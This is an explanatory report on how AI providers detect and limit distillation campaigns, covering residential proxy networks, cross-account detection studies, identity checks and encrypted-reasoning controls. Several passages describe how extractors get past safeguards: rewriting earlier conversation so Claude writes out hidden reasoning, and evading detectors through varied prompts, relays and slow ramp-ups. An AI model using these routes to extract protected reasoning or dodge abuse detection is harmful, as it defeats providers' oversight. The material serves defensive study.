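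Proxy services often say that all their participants have consented. Mi and colleagues concluded that this was not fully true of any of the five services they tested. They identified 237,029 of the relaying devices as internet-connected gadgets and considered these likely to be compromised. They also found 67 programs that relayed traffic, and antivirus tools flagged 50 of them as malicious.

### How large the networks are

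Published estimates of the size of residential proxy networks vary widely, partly because most researchers count IP addresses rather than devices. Internet providers often reassign home IP addresses, so one device can appear under many of them. Google Threat Intelligence Group estimated that NetNut had at least 2 million devices, while Layer3 Intel saw 33 million NetNut addresses in the network's last 30 days and 63.7 million over four months. If Google's estimate and the 30-day count are both right, there were up to 16 addresses per device. The ratio would be lower if NetNut had more devices than Google's minimum, or if it also sold capacity from partner networks that Google did not count.

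The figures for IPIDEA differ in the same way. The Hacker News (2026) reported that IPIDEA's website advertised more than 6.1 million addresses updated daily. IPinfo, which sells address data, counted 44.7 million across IPIDEA's brands from the third quarter of 2025 onwards in *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground*. Both figures can be correct, because the first is daily and the second is a total for several months.

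Lumen, a network operator, tracks nearly 20 million addresses a day across more than 30 groups of hijacked devices. Layer3 Intel, which also counts other residential proxies, estimates that more than 70 million addresses are live at any time.

Adding up the sizes of individual networks overstates the total because the networks overlap. IPinfo found that 46% of residential proxy addresses appeared in several services at once. Benjamin Brundage, whose company tracks proxy networks, told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that most of the lesser-known services resell one another's bandwidth.

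Resale also lets customers avoid the checks that the few more careful services make. KrebsOnSecurity describes two services that hold video calls with every customer and forbid resale. But in 2017, Mi and colleagues found a reseller that accepted bitcoin, did no background checks and sent its customers' traffic through the network of a larger service that did check its customers.

Extraction needs very little of this supply. Giving each of 5,000 accounts its own address would use only one in 4,000 of the addresses that Lumen sees each day.

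### Takedowns and what happened to supply

In May 2024, police arrested YunHe Wang, whom US prosecutors accuse of building the 911 S5 network from Windows computers hijacked with malware. The malware spread through free VPN programs and bundles that included pirated software, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*. The network covered more than 19 million IP addresses, and prosecutors allege that Wang made about $99 million selling access to them. Investigators seized over 70 servers and web domains linked to an attempt to rebuild the service under another name.

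Google took down IPIDEA's domains in January 2026, as Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) describes. Google had seen more than 550 hacking and espionage groups use the network in a single week that month, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* (2026). But IPIDEA recovered to nearly half its strength within hours. By July it had grown past its previous size and reached about 10 million addresses, Lumen's researchers said in CyberScoop's *Despite multiple takedowns, botnets continue to grow*.

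NetNut stayed down for longer. On 2 July the FBI announced that it had seized hundreds of NetNut's domains, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported, and Google disabled accounts that the operators used to control devices. Within two days, Layer3 Intel's hourly count fell below 1% of its normal level.

Layer3 Intel then checked how many of NetNut's addresses appeared on rival services over the next 14 days. Home IP addresses come and go anyway, so for comparison it ran the same check from a date in early June, when NetNut was operating normally.

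| Last seen on NetNut | Reappeared elsewhere, June comparison | Reappeared elsewhere, after takedown |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 days earlier | 86.29% | 78.81% |
| 3–6 days earlier | 62.63% | 60.38% |
| 7–13 days earlier | 49.28% | 46.49% |
| 14–30 days earlier | 37.06% | 35.22% |

Layer3 Intel estimates that the takedown removed 1.06 million of the 33 million addresses, or about 3%. Overall, about half of the 33 million did not reappear, but the June column shows that most of those would have disappeared without the takedown.

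That estimate depends on a single comparison month. An address that reappears may also belong to a different device, either because the internet provider reassigned it or because several homes share it. Layer3 Intel also openly criticizes Google's motives. But Google itself says that proxy operators who lose their devices start buying capacity from competitors, which supports the same conclusion.

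Takedowns can still interrupt a campaign for hours or days, and seized servers might hold customer records. But a pool of 5,000 accounts would run short of addresses only if takedowns removed nearly the whole supply.

### How well detection works

Lists of known proxy addresses are the simplest method, but old lists work badly. Public blocklists and threat databases contained only 2.20% of the addresses that Mi and colleagues found. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) recorded 2.12 million addresses by sending 58 million probes through two services. Only 11.87% of those addresses appeared in earlier research datasets. In the June column above, rival proxy services were still using 86% of the freshest addresses, but only 37% of those last seen two to four weeks earlier.

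Some companies therefore rent the proxies themselves and record the addresses as they change. Prosopo, which sells bot detection, says it does this. Layer3 Intel reports that Google Search has begun to show puzzles to visitors from known proxy addresses if their browsers have no history. An AI company could do the same on its sign-up page, but not for API requests, because they come from programs and there is no page to show a puzzle on.

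Another method detects proxies by comparing delays. When a proxy relays a connection, it answers the basic network messages itself, while the user's machine, further from the server, answers the higher-level ones. *CalcuLatency* (Ramesh, Winter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user in India who reaches a US server through Canada. The user's browser answers after 250 milliseconds and the Canadian machine after 35, and the 215-millisecond gap reveals the proxy.

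Ramesh and colleagues flagged any gap above 50 milliseconds. They wrongly flagged 2 of 210 direct connections. They missed 10.9% of VPN connections in their own tests and 36.1% of those from volunteers, mostly because the user and the VPN server were close together. They tested VPNs rather than residential proxies, and part of their method needs a browser. Without a browser, a provider can make a similar comparison using the messages that set up an encrypted connection. But if the customer is a transfer station, the delay depends on where the station's server is, so the provider learns nothing from it about the station's own customers.

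Delay tests can also fail if proxy services adapt. When Ali and colleagues simulated a proxy that changed its timing, an earlier detector caught only 8% of relayed connections, down from 99%. They had seen no sign of real services using such countermeasures.

Conflicting details in a connection can also suggest a proxy. Prosopo gives the example of a visitor whose software reports Windows while the connection behaves like Linux. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) explains that a proxy that repackages a customer's data may also leave less room in each packet. Prosopo acknowledges that any one such clue can have an innocent explanation, and it gives no error rates.

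Ali and colleagues ran the test closest to an AI company's position, using only what a server can see. They collected 10,000 direct connections and 1,643 relayed ones to 100 websites, then trained a classifier mainly on the timing and size of the first 20 packets of each connection. In the main test, it caught 98.15% of relayed connections and wrongly flagged 0.2% of direct ones. They then reduced the number of relayed connections while keeping the same 2,000 direct ones. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

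| Relayed connections in the test | Caught | Direct connections wrongly flagged | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | 4 | 96% |
| 60 | 59 | 4 | 94% |
| 20 | 20 | 4 | 83% |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 71% |

The classifier makes the same four mistakes every time, but they matter more when real proxies are rarer. If only one connection in a thousand came through a proxy, about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. Four mistakes are too few to measure the error rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.05% and 0.5%.

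Checking many connections from one account helps only if the classifier's mistakes are independent. A customer with an unusual office network might trigger it every time. The study also covered only one proxy service and simulated web browsing, so its error rates may not hold for API traffic.

Home internet providers are better placed to find the relaying devices because they can see the long-lasting connections between a device and the proxy's gateway. With that view of the traffic, Ali and colleagues detected 98.08% of gateway connections, and 99.42% of the connections they flagged were gateway connections. An AI company would need the providers' cooperation to benefit from this.

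### Who else is behind the address

Blocking an address affects everyone who uses it, and mobile carriers and other internet providers often put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) found that less than 2% of active addresses accounted for over 40% of traffic. If 1,000 developers shared an address with a cap of 50 requests a minute, each could send only one request every 20 minutes. Heavily shared addresses are far less common in the newer IPv6 system, except at some mobile carriers.

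Shared IP addresses also produce false links between accounts. Two customers with the same address may be part of the same campaign, or they may just use the same phone company. If a streaming box relays proxy traffic without its owner's knowledge, the owner's account can appear to belong to one of the proxy's customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that such owners' legitimate traffic may be flagged or blocked.

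Millions of people depend on proxies to get around government censorship, and censors are also trying to detect those proxies (Xue, Stanley and colleagues, 2025, *The Discriminative Power of Cross-layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic*). A provider that bans every proxy user would shut out many of these people, including some in countries it is willing to serve.

A provider can reduce the harm by treating a suspicious address as a reason to investigate. When Anthropic detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require the customer to verify their identity. An honest customer flagged by mistake can then keep the account by passing the check.

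## How can a provider find a campaign that no single account reveals?

A provider can look for groups of accounts that behave more alike than unrelated customers would. Shared payment details and synchronised requests link many fraudulent accounts, and the prompts alone can expose a campaign built on one template. This approach is much less effective when a campaign is a small share of all traffic or forwards real customers' requests. It also flags honest groups, such as researchers who run the same test from several accounts.

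### Counting across accounts

Suppose a provider's customers normally send variations on one prompt template a total of 10 times a day. One day, 2,000 accounts each send five. Five requests are normal for an account and well below its rate limit, but a provider that counts requests by template across all accounts would easily notice the total rise from 10 to 10,000.

In February, Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it had seen in distillation traffic. It tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning". A consultant might write the same prompt for ordinary work. Variations of such a prompt revealed the campaigns because they arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

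Much smaller surges would also stand out if customers acted independently. The daily count for the family above would then follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events with a steady average, and would reach 25 on about one day in 21,000. A provider that tracked a million such families and flagged any that reached 25 would still get about 47 false alarms a day. With a threshold of 40 it would get almost none, and 2,000 accounts sending one request each would produce a count fifty times that high.

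However, a popular tutorial or a homework deadline can lead many unrelated customers to send the same prompt overnight, so the provider also has to look at who sent it. It collects signals about the accounts, links accounts that share unusual signals, and scores each group by how unlikely its behaviour would be if the accounts were unrelated. It then tries to work out which organisation is behind the group, and acts on all the accounts together.

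### Signals and their innocent explanations

In advisory AA26-251A, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for usage out of proportion to the subscription, new accounts that immediately run at maximum, and throughput on the scale of a large enterprise. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists further signs from the advisory, including similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and up to millions of queries on a single topic. Most of these signs also have innocent explanations.

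| Signal | Why an extractor might produce it | Who else might |
|---|---|---|
| Shared payment details | One operator pays for many accounts | A firm that pays for several departments |
| Synchronised timing | One program hands out the requests | Customers whose scheduled jobs start on the hour |
| Variations on one prompt | One program writes the prompts | Users of the same app or published template |
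| Maximum use from the first day | The operator expects a ban | A firm moving a finished product from another provider |
| Use out of proportion to the subscription | Many people or programs share a flat-price plan | A developer who leaves an agent running overnight |
| Frequent switching between models | Software uses whichever model is available | Researchers comparing models |
| Huge volume on one topic | The student model needs training in one skill | A company sorting an old archive |

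Providers check for maximum use one account at a time, so it exposes only campaigns that use each account heavily. The known campaigns averaged between 2 and 857 requests per account per day, which suggests that many do not. The subscription signal should work better against resellers, who make the most money from a flat-price plan by using all of it. According to SecureWorld, the agencies singled out StepFun for spreading its sessions across a pool of employees' accounts.

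### Linking the accounts

A detail shared by several accounts is stronger evidence that they are connected if unrelated customers rarely share it. A shared payment card is therefore much stronger evidence than a shared mobile IP address.

Timing needs more care because there are so many pairs of accounts. Suppose a million accounts each send one request a day at a random minute. They form about 500 billion pairs, of which about 347 million would match to the minute by chance each day. About 241,000 pairs would match two days running and 167 three days running, but probably none would match four days running. Four matches in a row are therefore strong evidence of coordination, while a single match is very weak evidence. Scheduled jobs weaken this test, since thousands of unrelated programs start at midnight.

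If account A shares a card with B, and B shares an address with C, simple grouping software will put all three in one group. A single heavily shared address could therefore join thousands of unrelated accounts. A provider can avoid most such mistakes by ignoring very common traits, or by requiring two separate links before it adds an account to a group.

In its July case, OpenAI expanded the group from 4,000 users to 15,000 by finding related prompts, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. At least part of the increase may have come from a wider search rather than a growing campaign. A wider search also brings in more accounts whose involvement is uncertain.

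### From one client to many

Early defences against model copying monitored each customer separately. *PRADA* (2018), by Juuti and colleagues, protects image classifiers, which are models that label pictures. For each new image a client sends, PRADA measures the distance to the most similar earlier image with the same label. The researchers expected these distances to follow a bell curve for ordinary clients. Attackers at the time generated artificial images at controlled distances from one another, which distorted the curve. Once a client has sent about 100 images, PRADA tests how well the distances fit a bell curve and raises an alarm if the fit is too poor.

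On a model that recognizes handwritten digits, PRADA caught one attack after 120 images, with no false alarms among the simulated honest clients. It caught a slower attack after 5,560 images. To restore the bell curve with dummy images, an attacker would have needed three to ten times as many dummies as useful images.

Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could evade PRADA by splitting the queries among enough clients. An attacker with 20,000 accounts could send 99 images from each, or 1.98 million in total, before PRADA tested any of them.

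*D-ADD* (2025) also reports that PRADA is insensitive to later attacks that use ordinary pictures from other collections instead of artificial ones. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applied the original PRADA method to prompts for language models. It flagged 49.0% of attackers and 51.6% of ordinary users, which is no better than chance.

*Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (Javed and Paxson, 2013) addresses a similar problem in security, where attackers guess passwords from many computers and each computer tries only a few times. The method first looks for a significant rise in failed log-ins across a whole site, which shows when an attack took place. It then works out which of the computers active at that time seem to have coordinated. In eight years of records from a site with several thousand users, it found dozens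 of distributed attacks, some of which lasted for months. Counting the prompt family in the earlier example follows the same order, starting with the total and then finding out who contributed to it.

Facebook used a system called SynchroTrap to find fake and hijacked accounts that acted together. Cao, Yang and colleagues describe it in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (2014). SynchroTrap measures how often accounts take the same action at about the same time, then groups those that keep matching over a sustained period. Within a month, it found more than two million malicious accounts and 1,156 large campaigns on Facebook and Instagram.

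Fake accounts on a social network often have to act on the same thing, such as the page they are promoting. An extractor's accounts can send different requests, because a student model learns more from 10,000 different questions than from one question asked 10,000 times. A detector for extraction therefore has to link different requests that serve the same purpose.

### Detecting extraction from the prompts

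Anthropic has built classifiers (models trained to sort requests into categories) to detect extraction, including attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning. In September, Anthropic said it blocks requests and bans the accounts behind them when it is confident that they belong to a campaign. Some campaigns should be easy to search for once somebody has noticed them. For example, Alibaba's software added the same prompt to each request, telling Claude to put its reasoning between text tags before answering. Anthropic has not published the classifiers' error rates, so the best public figures come from academic tests on much smaller datasets.

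Liu, Guo and Dong tested batches of 1,500 requests, which could come from any number of accounts. Their software turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then compares the new batch with past honest traffic by calculating

(average similarity within the new batch) + (average similarity within the old batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

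The result, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is near zero if both batches contain the same mix of requests and grows as they diverge. The researchers set the alarm threshold by comparing honest batches with one another, so a provider could start without any examples of extraction.

The detector raised false alarms on 0.3% of honest batches. It caught 59.0% of batches in which 5% of the requests came from an attacker, 93.7% when the share was 10%, and all of them when it was 25% or more. It worked much better on larger batches. In a smaller test with a 5% attacker share, it caught 74.4% of batches of 1,500 requests but only 1.2% of batches of 100, which contain five attack requests each.

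The same method did worse on real traffic from later weeks. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, found that it raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks when set to allow them in 1%, probably because people's requests change over time. Liu, Guo and Dong drew their honest test batches from the same collections as their reference traffic, so they didn't test their detector on topics that emerged later. An alarm on a batch also doesn't show which accounts caused it.

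Khilar also tried to find the accounts, using only their prompts. The data came from a public log of real conversations with ChatGPT, with each scrambled IP address treated as an account. Khilar replaced 50 honest accounts with accounts run by a simulated extractor, which together sent about 1,640 requests a week. Each of these accounts averaged fewer than five requests a day, no more than an ordinary user in the log.

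Each week, Khilar's software summarised every account's topics as a direction away from the average of the previous month's traffic. It then looked for a set of accounts that pointed the same way, and compared that set with the most similar-looking sets from past weeks. The first version also weighted each account's distance from the average, but an extractor could shrink that distance by padding its requests with ordinary prompts. Padding does not change the direction, so Khilar built a second version that ignores distance.

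Khilar tuned both versions on earlier weeks, then fixed the settings and ran each version once on 17 later weeks. The table shows how often each raised an alarm.

| What the 50 accounts sent | Distance and direction | Direction only |
|---|---|---|
| Maths questions from a training dataset | 86% | 100% |
| Half maths questions, half ordinary prompts | 0% | 57% |
| Real users' prompts, half of them about maths | 0% | 4% |
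| Real users' prompts, chosen at random | 0% | 0% |
| Nothing (no campaign that week) | 1.8% | 1.9% |

Detectors that examined one account at a time caught at most 1% of the campaigns Khilar tried in the earlier weeks. Grouping the accounts therefore helped greatly, at least for a campaign with a narrow subject.

However, the simulated extractor ran between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each test. A real campaign's share could be much smaller. Fifty accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%, and even the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report would be only 2.4% of a million customers. When Khilar reduced the extractor's share to 2.5% or less, none of the detectors caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms low. In many of these larger tests, the extractor's accounts still looked more alike than any honest group, but the software failed to identify them.

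Payment and timing links could help with that. When Khilar supplied 30% of the extractor's accounts from the start, the software used their prompts to find 96–100% of the full group. Those figures are optimistic, because Khilar knew the answer when setting the thresholds and told the software how many accounts to look for. They still suggest that a provider could use a shared card or address to identify the first few hundred accounts, then use those accounts' prompts to find the rest.

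### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose one account in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a test flags 99% of fraudulent accounts and 1% of honest ones. Among a million accounts, the test flags 990 of the 1,000 fraudulent accounts and 9,990 of the 999,000 honest ones. Only 9% of the 10,980 flagged accounts are fraudulent.

For nine out of ten flagged accounts to be fraudulent, the test could wrongly flag only 110 honest accounts, about one in 9,000. Running a second test with the same error rates on the flagged accounts would achieve nearly the same result if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. It would keep 980 of the 990 fraudulent accounts and about 100 of the 9,990 honest ones, so 91% of the accounts still flagged would be fraudulent.

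Testing linked accounts together can be even more accurate. If 20 linked accounts belong to honest users and the test's errors are independent, the chance that it flags five or more of them is about one in 730,000. If all 20 belong to an extractor, the test will usually flag every one.

But false alarms within an honest group are rarely independent. Twenty students with the same assignment send similar prompts in the same week, so if one triggers the test, most of the others probably will. A lawful reseller's customers share payment details and addresses. A company may run hundreds of agents from one template around the clock. eSecurity Planet notes that heavy use by large businesses can also produce some of the signals in the advisory.

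Khilar simulated one such case, in which honest teams used 3 or 10 accounts to test a language model on a standard set of school maths problems, as researchers often do. The teams set off the detector in about 80% of the earlier weeks, as often as distillation did, because it detects an unusual shared topic and cannot determine what a customer will do with the answers.

Khilar also proves a limit that applies to any detector of this kind. Suppose honest groups that behave exactly like an extractor appear in a fraction π of weeks, and the detector fires on that behaviour with probability p. The honest groups alone then cause false alarms in at least πp of all weeks. To keep false alarms at or below a rate α, the provider needs

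p ≤ α/π.

If such a group appears in 5% of weeks and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1%, the detector can catch the campaign in at most 20% of weeks. Better software cannot raise this limit, so the provider needs other evidence to distinguish the two groups, such as who is paying or whether anyone answers when it asks what the work is for.

### Varied prompts, relays and slow starts

An extractor can vary its prompts. If the 10,000 requests in the first example were spread over 1,000 families that each normally appear 10 times a day, each family's daily count would rise from 10 to 20. A family reaches 20 by chance about once in 290 days, so no single family would attract attention. Their combined count would rise from 10,000 to 20,000, a hundred standard deviations above normal, but a provider would see this only if it knew which families to add up. Embeddings help identify those families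 because reworded prompts on one subject still get similar numbers.

Hiding makes a campaign's answers less useful for training, and how much less depends on what the student model already knows. Khilar trained a very small model on the answers each simulated campaign would have collected. Answers to 3,000 dataset questions raised its score on the school maths test by 10.4 percentage points. The same number of answers from the best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by only 4.4 points, because the extractor had few prompts that were both useful for maths and typical of ordinary users.

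A different small model, which could already do some maths, gained 9.8 points from 100 questions and learned as much from natural-looking prompts as from conspicuous ones. It was mostly learning how to present its answers. The companies accused of extraction also start with capable models, so they may lose little by using natural-looking prompts to improve skills those models partly have. They should lose more when the skills are new to the models. Khilar's models were far smaller than any of theirs, so both results are only a rough guide.

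For an extractor whose accounts the provider is already watching, Khilar works out how many extra useful requests it could send without being detected. If a share p of ordinary requests is useful to the extractor, and its accounts send n requests in total, the maximum excess is about

√(2p(1 − p)n ln(1/α)).

In the ChatGPT log, p was 1.48%. Over 12 weeks at 1,640 requests a week, ordinary users would send about 291 useful requests, and the extractor could add only 51. To double the 51, it would have to send four times as much traffic. The formula assumes the provider knows which accounts to watch, so an undiscovered group could add many more.

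Relayed requests avoid this trade-off because a laboratory that forwards its customers' work to Claude is sending natural prompts. If relayed traffic matches ordinary traffic in every respect, no detector that reads only prompts can tell them apart. Khilar did not test a relay, and a real one might be detectable because it mixes many people's unrelated conversations in one account. The separate requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek used to recover hidden reasoning could also stand out.

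Detectors that learn what is normal from recent traffic can learn to treat an attack as normal. When a simulated campaign grew slowly during the weeks that Khilar's software used for calibration, detection by the direction-only version fell from 98% to 32%, and the other version almost stopped working. Attack requests in the reference traffic can also cause false alarms. When Liu, Guo and Dong mixed in 5% attack requests, their detector flagged 62.7% of honest batches.

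A provider could compare new traffic with an old, clean sample instead of a recent one, but then ordinary changes in traffic look suspicious. When Khilar set thresholds once, using early weeks, they gave false alarms in 12% of later weeks. Khilar recommends keeping a frozen sample alongside the recent one and watching for thresholds that drift.

The provider can also test for connections by slowing a suspected group of accounts during randomly chosen weeks. If other accounts take over the work each time, they are probably connected to the group. In Khilar's simulations, this test exposed every campaign that moved its slowed work to other accounts, but it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82–98% of the time. Running 12 one-week rounds takes nearly three months, during which an operation of Alibaba's size could collect more than 150 million exchanges.

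### What the provider can store

To compare accounts, a provider has to keep records about all of them, and most belong to honest customers. Some businesses have agreements that the provider will not store their prompts. If a provider deletes prompts after 30 days, an investigator who discovers a new extraction template can search only the last 30 days for it, even if the campaign has run for three months.

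A provider might check each prompt on arrival and store only the account, a count and a hash of the template, rather than the full text. That would have been enough to find the 2,000 accounts in the first example. But a small change of wording changes the hash, so this method would miss varied prompts. Embeddings stay similar when a prompt is reworded because they preserve its meaning. That also means they can reveal a good deal about what a customer wrote, so a promise not to store prompts might well rule them out.

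*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system of the same name, in which Claude summarises conversations with instructions to leave out private details. The system then groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small to protect the people in them. Anthropic says Clio helped it find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke its rules. For safety work, a small number of authorised staff can trace a group back to its accounts. This makes Clio less private, but Anthropic could not use it to ban anyone otherwise.

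None of this helps Anthropic on Amazon's Bedrock. Only AWS could compare the prompts there, and it would see only the part of a campaign that used its own platform.

### Acting on the whole group

Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious activity to a specific organisation and then act against all of that activity, instead of banning proxy accounts one by one. If an operator adds about 556 accounts a day, as Alibaba's apparently did, a provider that bans 500 a day will never shrink a pool of 5,000. If the provider bans all 5,000 at once, the operator needs about nine days to rebuild.

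When a provider bans accounts gradually, the operator also learns what the provider has noticed. If every banned account used one card issuer and the survivors used another, the operator knows what to change. The provider can prevent this comparison by banning all the accounts at once, so that none survive.

When Alibaba moved to its second pool, a provider that had linked the first pool to an organisation could have looked for the same fixed prompt, software or working habits elsewhere, while one that knew only which accounts shared a card would have had to start again. Attribution for this purpose requires less certainty than a public accusation does.

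Extraction continues while a provider maps the whole group. At its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba could have collected up to 21 million more during another week of investigation. A provider can reduce the loss by blocking the most valuable requests, such as those that draw out hidden reasoning, while it continues to trace the accounts. The operator would notice the blocking but would not learn which accounts the provider had linked.

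Banning accounts as a group also makes each mistake affect more people. Wrongly linking accounts to a campaign could cut off an entire university department instead of one person. A cautious provider would ban the accounts with several independent links to the campaign and ask those with one weak link to verify their identity. OpenAI appears to have made some distinction of this kind in July, since The Tribune reports that it banned some fraudulent accounts and restricted others.

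The agencies also recommend giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. SecureWorld points out that legitimate heavy users may now wonder whether their own answers have been downgraded. If only 9% of a test's alarms are correct, about ten honest customers would get worse answers for every extractor who does. Those customers may never find out, so they may not complain as they could if they lost their accounts.

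## What can be limited other than the account?

A provider can ask customers for something harder to obtain in bulk than an account, make each answer less useful for training, or make extraction attempts more expensive. The best reported results come from protecting the model's reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90–99%. Identity checks make accounts more expensive, but people already sell verified identities. Protecting one model can also lead extractors to switch to another, as Zhipu did when it gave up on Fable.

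### Verified people and companies

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, according to Qian. Only certain uses or warning signs trigger the check, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail it. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused any business more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever that business operates.

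In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations that use its API to present a government ID for access to some of its most advanced models. One ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. If every account had to pass such a check, an operator adding 556 accounts a day, as Alibaba's apparently did, would need about 50,000 different IDs in 90 days.

But IDs and faces are for sale too. Qian describes forgers who use AI to produce documents and faces, and agents who recruit real people in lower-income countries to complete the checks. The claim about recruitment rests partly on informal conversations, but it has a documented precedent. Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to prove that each user is a different human, led to a black market where scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30.

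At $30 an account, Alibaba's accounts between April and June would have added 2.6 cents to the cost of each exchange, and those in Anthropic's February report 4.5 cents. Moonshot's relay accounts, which carried far fewer exchanges each, would have added 54 cents. A check at that price would therefore add much more to the cost of each exchange for campaigns that make few exchanges per account. The price of an iris scan is only a rough guide to the price of passing an ID check, though. A provider can also ask for another selfie later, when the person in the first one may be hard to find.

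Identity checks require honest customers to hand over sensitive documents, and some have no accepted ID. People who sell the use of their faces to pass these checks may be harmed more, since Qian warns that buyers can reuse the same identity to open fraudulent bank accounts. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers, but it misses some users the check is meant to stop. Qian mentions still being able to use Claude from mainland China through a VPN without triggering the check.

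Verifying a company adds little protection if its owners hide behind another company. The ownership rule could be enforced against MiniMax's alleged shell company only if somebody discovered its connection to MiniMax.

A stricter approach is to give access only to approved organisations. Anthropic first released its Mythos models to a small group of them, and by September it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview. The restriction also kept everyone else from using the models.

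### Payment cards

A provider can apply one limit to all the accounts that share a payment card. This restricts an operator only if cards are hard to get, and the operators of Alibaba's first pool paid with virtual cards, which exist only as electronic numbers and are easy to issue in quantity. Refusing virtual cards would cause trouble for honest firms that use them to control staff spending, and wouldn't stop anyone with stolen physical cards. Card checks are probably more useful for linking accounts than for limiting how many an operator can open.

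### Slower starts for new accounts

Lower limits for new organisations, like those in Anthropic's Evaluation tier, make time scarce. Suppose a new account may send 20 requests on its first day, 40 on its second, and 20 more each day after that. Over D days it can send

10D(D + 1)

requests, which comes to 420 in six days and 9,300 in thirty. An account that survives five times as long can carry 22 times as much.

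Slow starts and quick bans therefore make each other more effective. Between April and June, Alibaba's accounts apparently lasted about six days and carried 1,150 exchanges each. Under this rule, the campaign would have needed almost three times as many accounts for the same traffic. The rule would also slow down honest developers, because a coding agent can use up 20 requests on its first task. The provider could let new users skip the wait by verifying their identity.

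The rule also has to define what counts as account history. If the limit rises with age alone, an operator can register accounts early and leave them idle. If it rises with paid use alone, the operator can qualify for a higher limit through the extraction itself. Google requires both for its higher tiers, so idle accounts don't qualify and new accounts have to wait even if they spend heavily. Anthropic has not published figures on how much its lower starting limits have reduced extraction.

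### Users behind a reseller

A provider could give each user a separate allowance by using the hashed identifiers that lawful resellers and apps pass on. But one person could open several accounts with a reseller and get an allowance for each, so the limit depends on how well the reseller's sign-up checks prevent duplicate accounts.

If a reseller's total allowance grows with the number of users it reports, a dishonest reseller can raise it by inventing users. This is the same Sybil problem as one customer opening many accounts. It would be safer to cap the reseller's total and use the user identifiers only to divide it. Stable identifiers also reduce privacy, even when everyone is honest, because they let the provider follow one person's requests over time without knowing the person's name.

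### Summarised and encrypted reasoning

Providers can also withhold the reasoning behind each answer so that an extractor learns less from it. OpenAI found an advantage for student models trained on exact reasoning, but OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that further training partly removed it. The student trained on exact reasoning then did better only when both students could use the most computing power tested, and the student trained on summaries did better with less. Summaries and final answers are evidently still good training material.

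The model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so the provider sends the customer an encrypted copy that the customer can't read. The customer's program returns the copy with the next request. Tom's Hardware explains that this saves the provider from storing the reasoning.

Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this without breaking the encryption, by saving references to Claude's reasoning and then getting Claude to write out the full text in new conversations. OpenAI saw similar attempts in July. Independent researchers also found that they could make a company's weaker model reveal its stronger model's reasoning. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, and could no longer carry out the same attacks after the companies acknowledged their report.

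Hiding the reasoning hurts honest users. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them when an agent works unattended. The reasoning is often the first sign that the agent has gone wrong, so without it a person may notice only after the agent has done something destructive. A summary gives some of this warning, but it may leave out the detail that would reveal the problem.

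### Fixing the earlier conversation

A common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning was to change the conversation that came before it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check against this. When a customer returns encrypted reasoning, the API verifies that it comes with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error. Developers can instead choose to drop the affected reasoning and have Claude continue without it.

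Anthropic first applied the rule to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because new accounts had the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse. Older accounts are exempt on Claude Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. The exemption would have made older accounts more valuable to extractors, but the rule covers all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

On several of these models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or one linked to it, can reuse it. If any other account sends it, the API drops it. An extractor that loses an account to a ban therefore can't carry its encrypted transcripts over to an unlinked account. A transfer station that switches accounts mid-task also loses the reasoning, which makes the next response slower and uses more tokens. Rotating accounts more often helps an operator avoid ordinary rate limits but makes this control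 more disruptive.

The rule also applies to customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. It is especially useful on Amazon's Bedrock, where Anthropic can't inspect prompts for signs of extraction.

Some honest developers have to rewrite their software, because many agents shorten old messages to save space, insert reminders or change their tools during a task, and any of these can trigger an error. Anthropic has added approved ways to shorten messages and change tools. It advises against relying on dropped reasoning because this can greatly increase the number of output tokens. Keeping the conversation fixed does help these developers by letting the API reuse more cached text.

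### How the protections have fared

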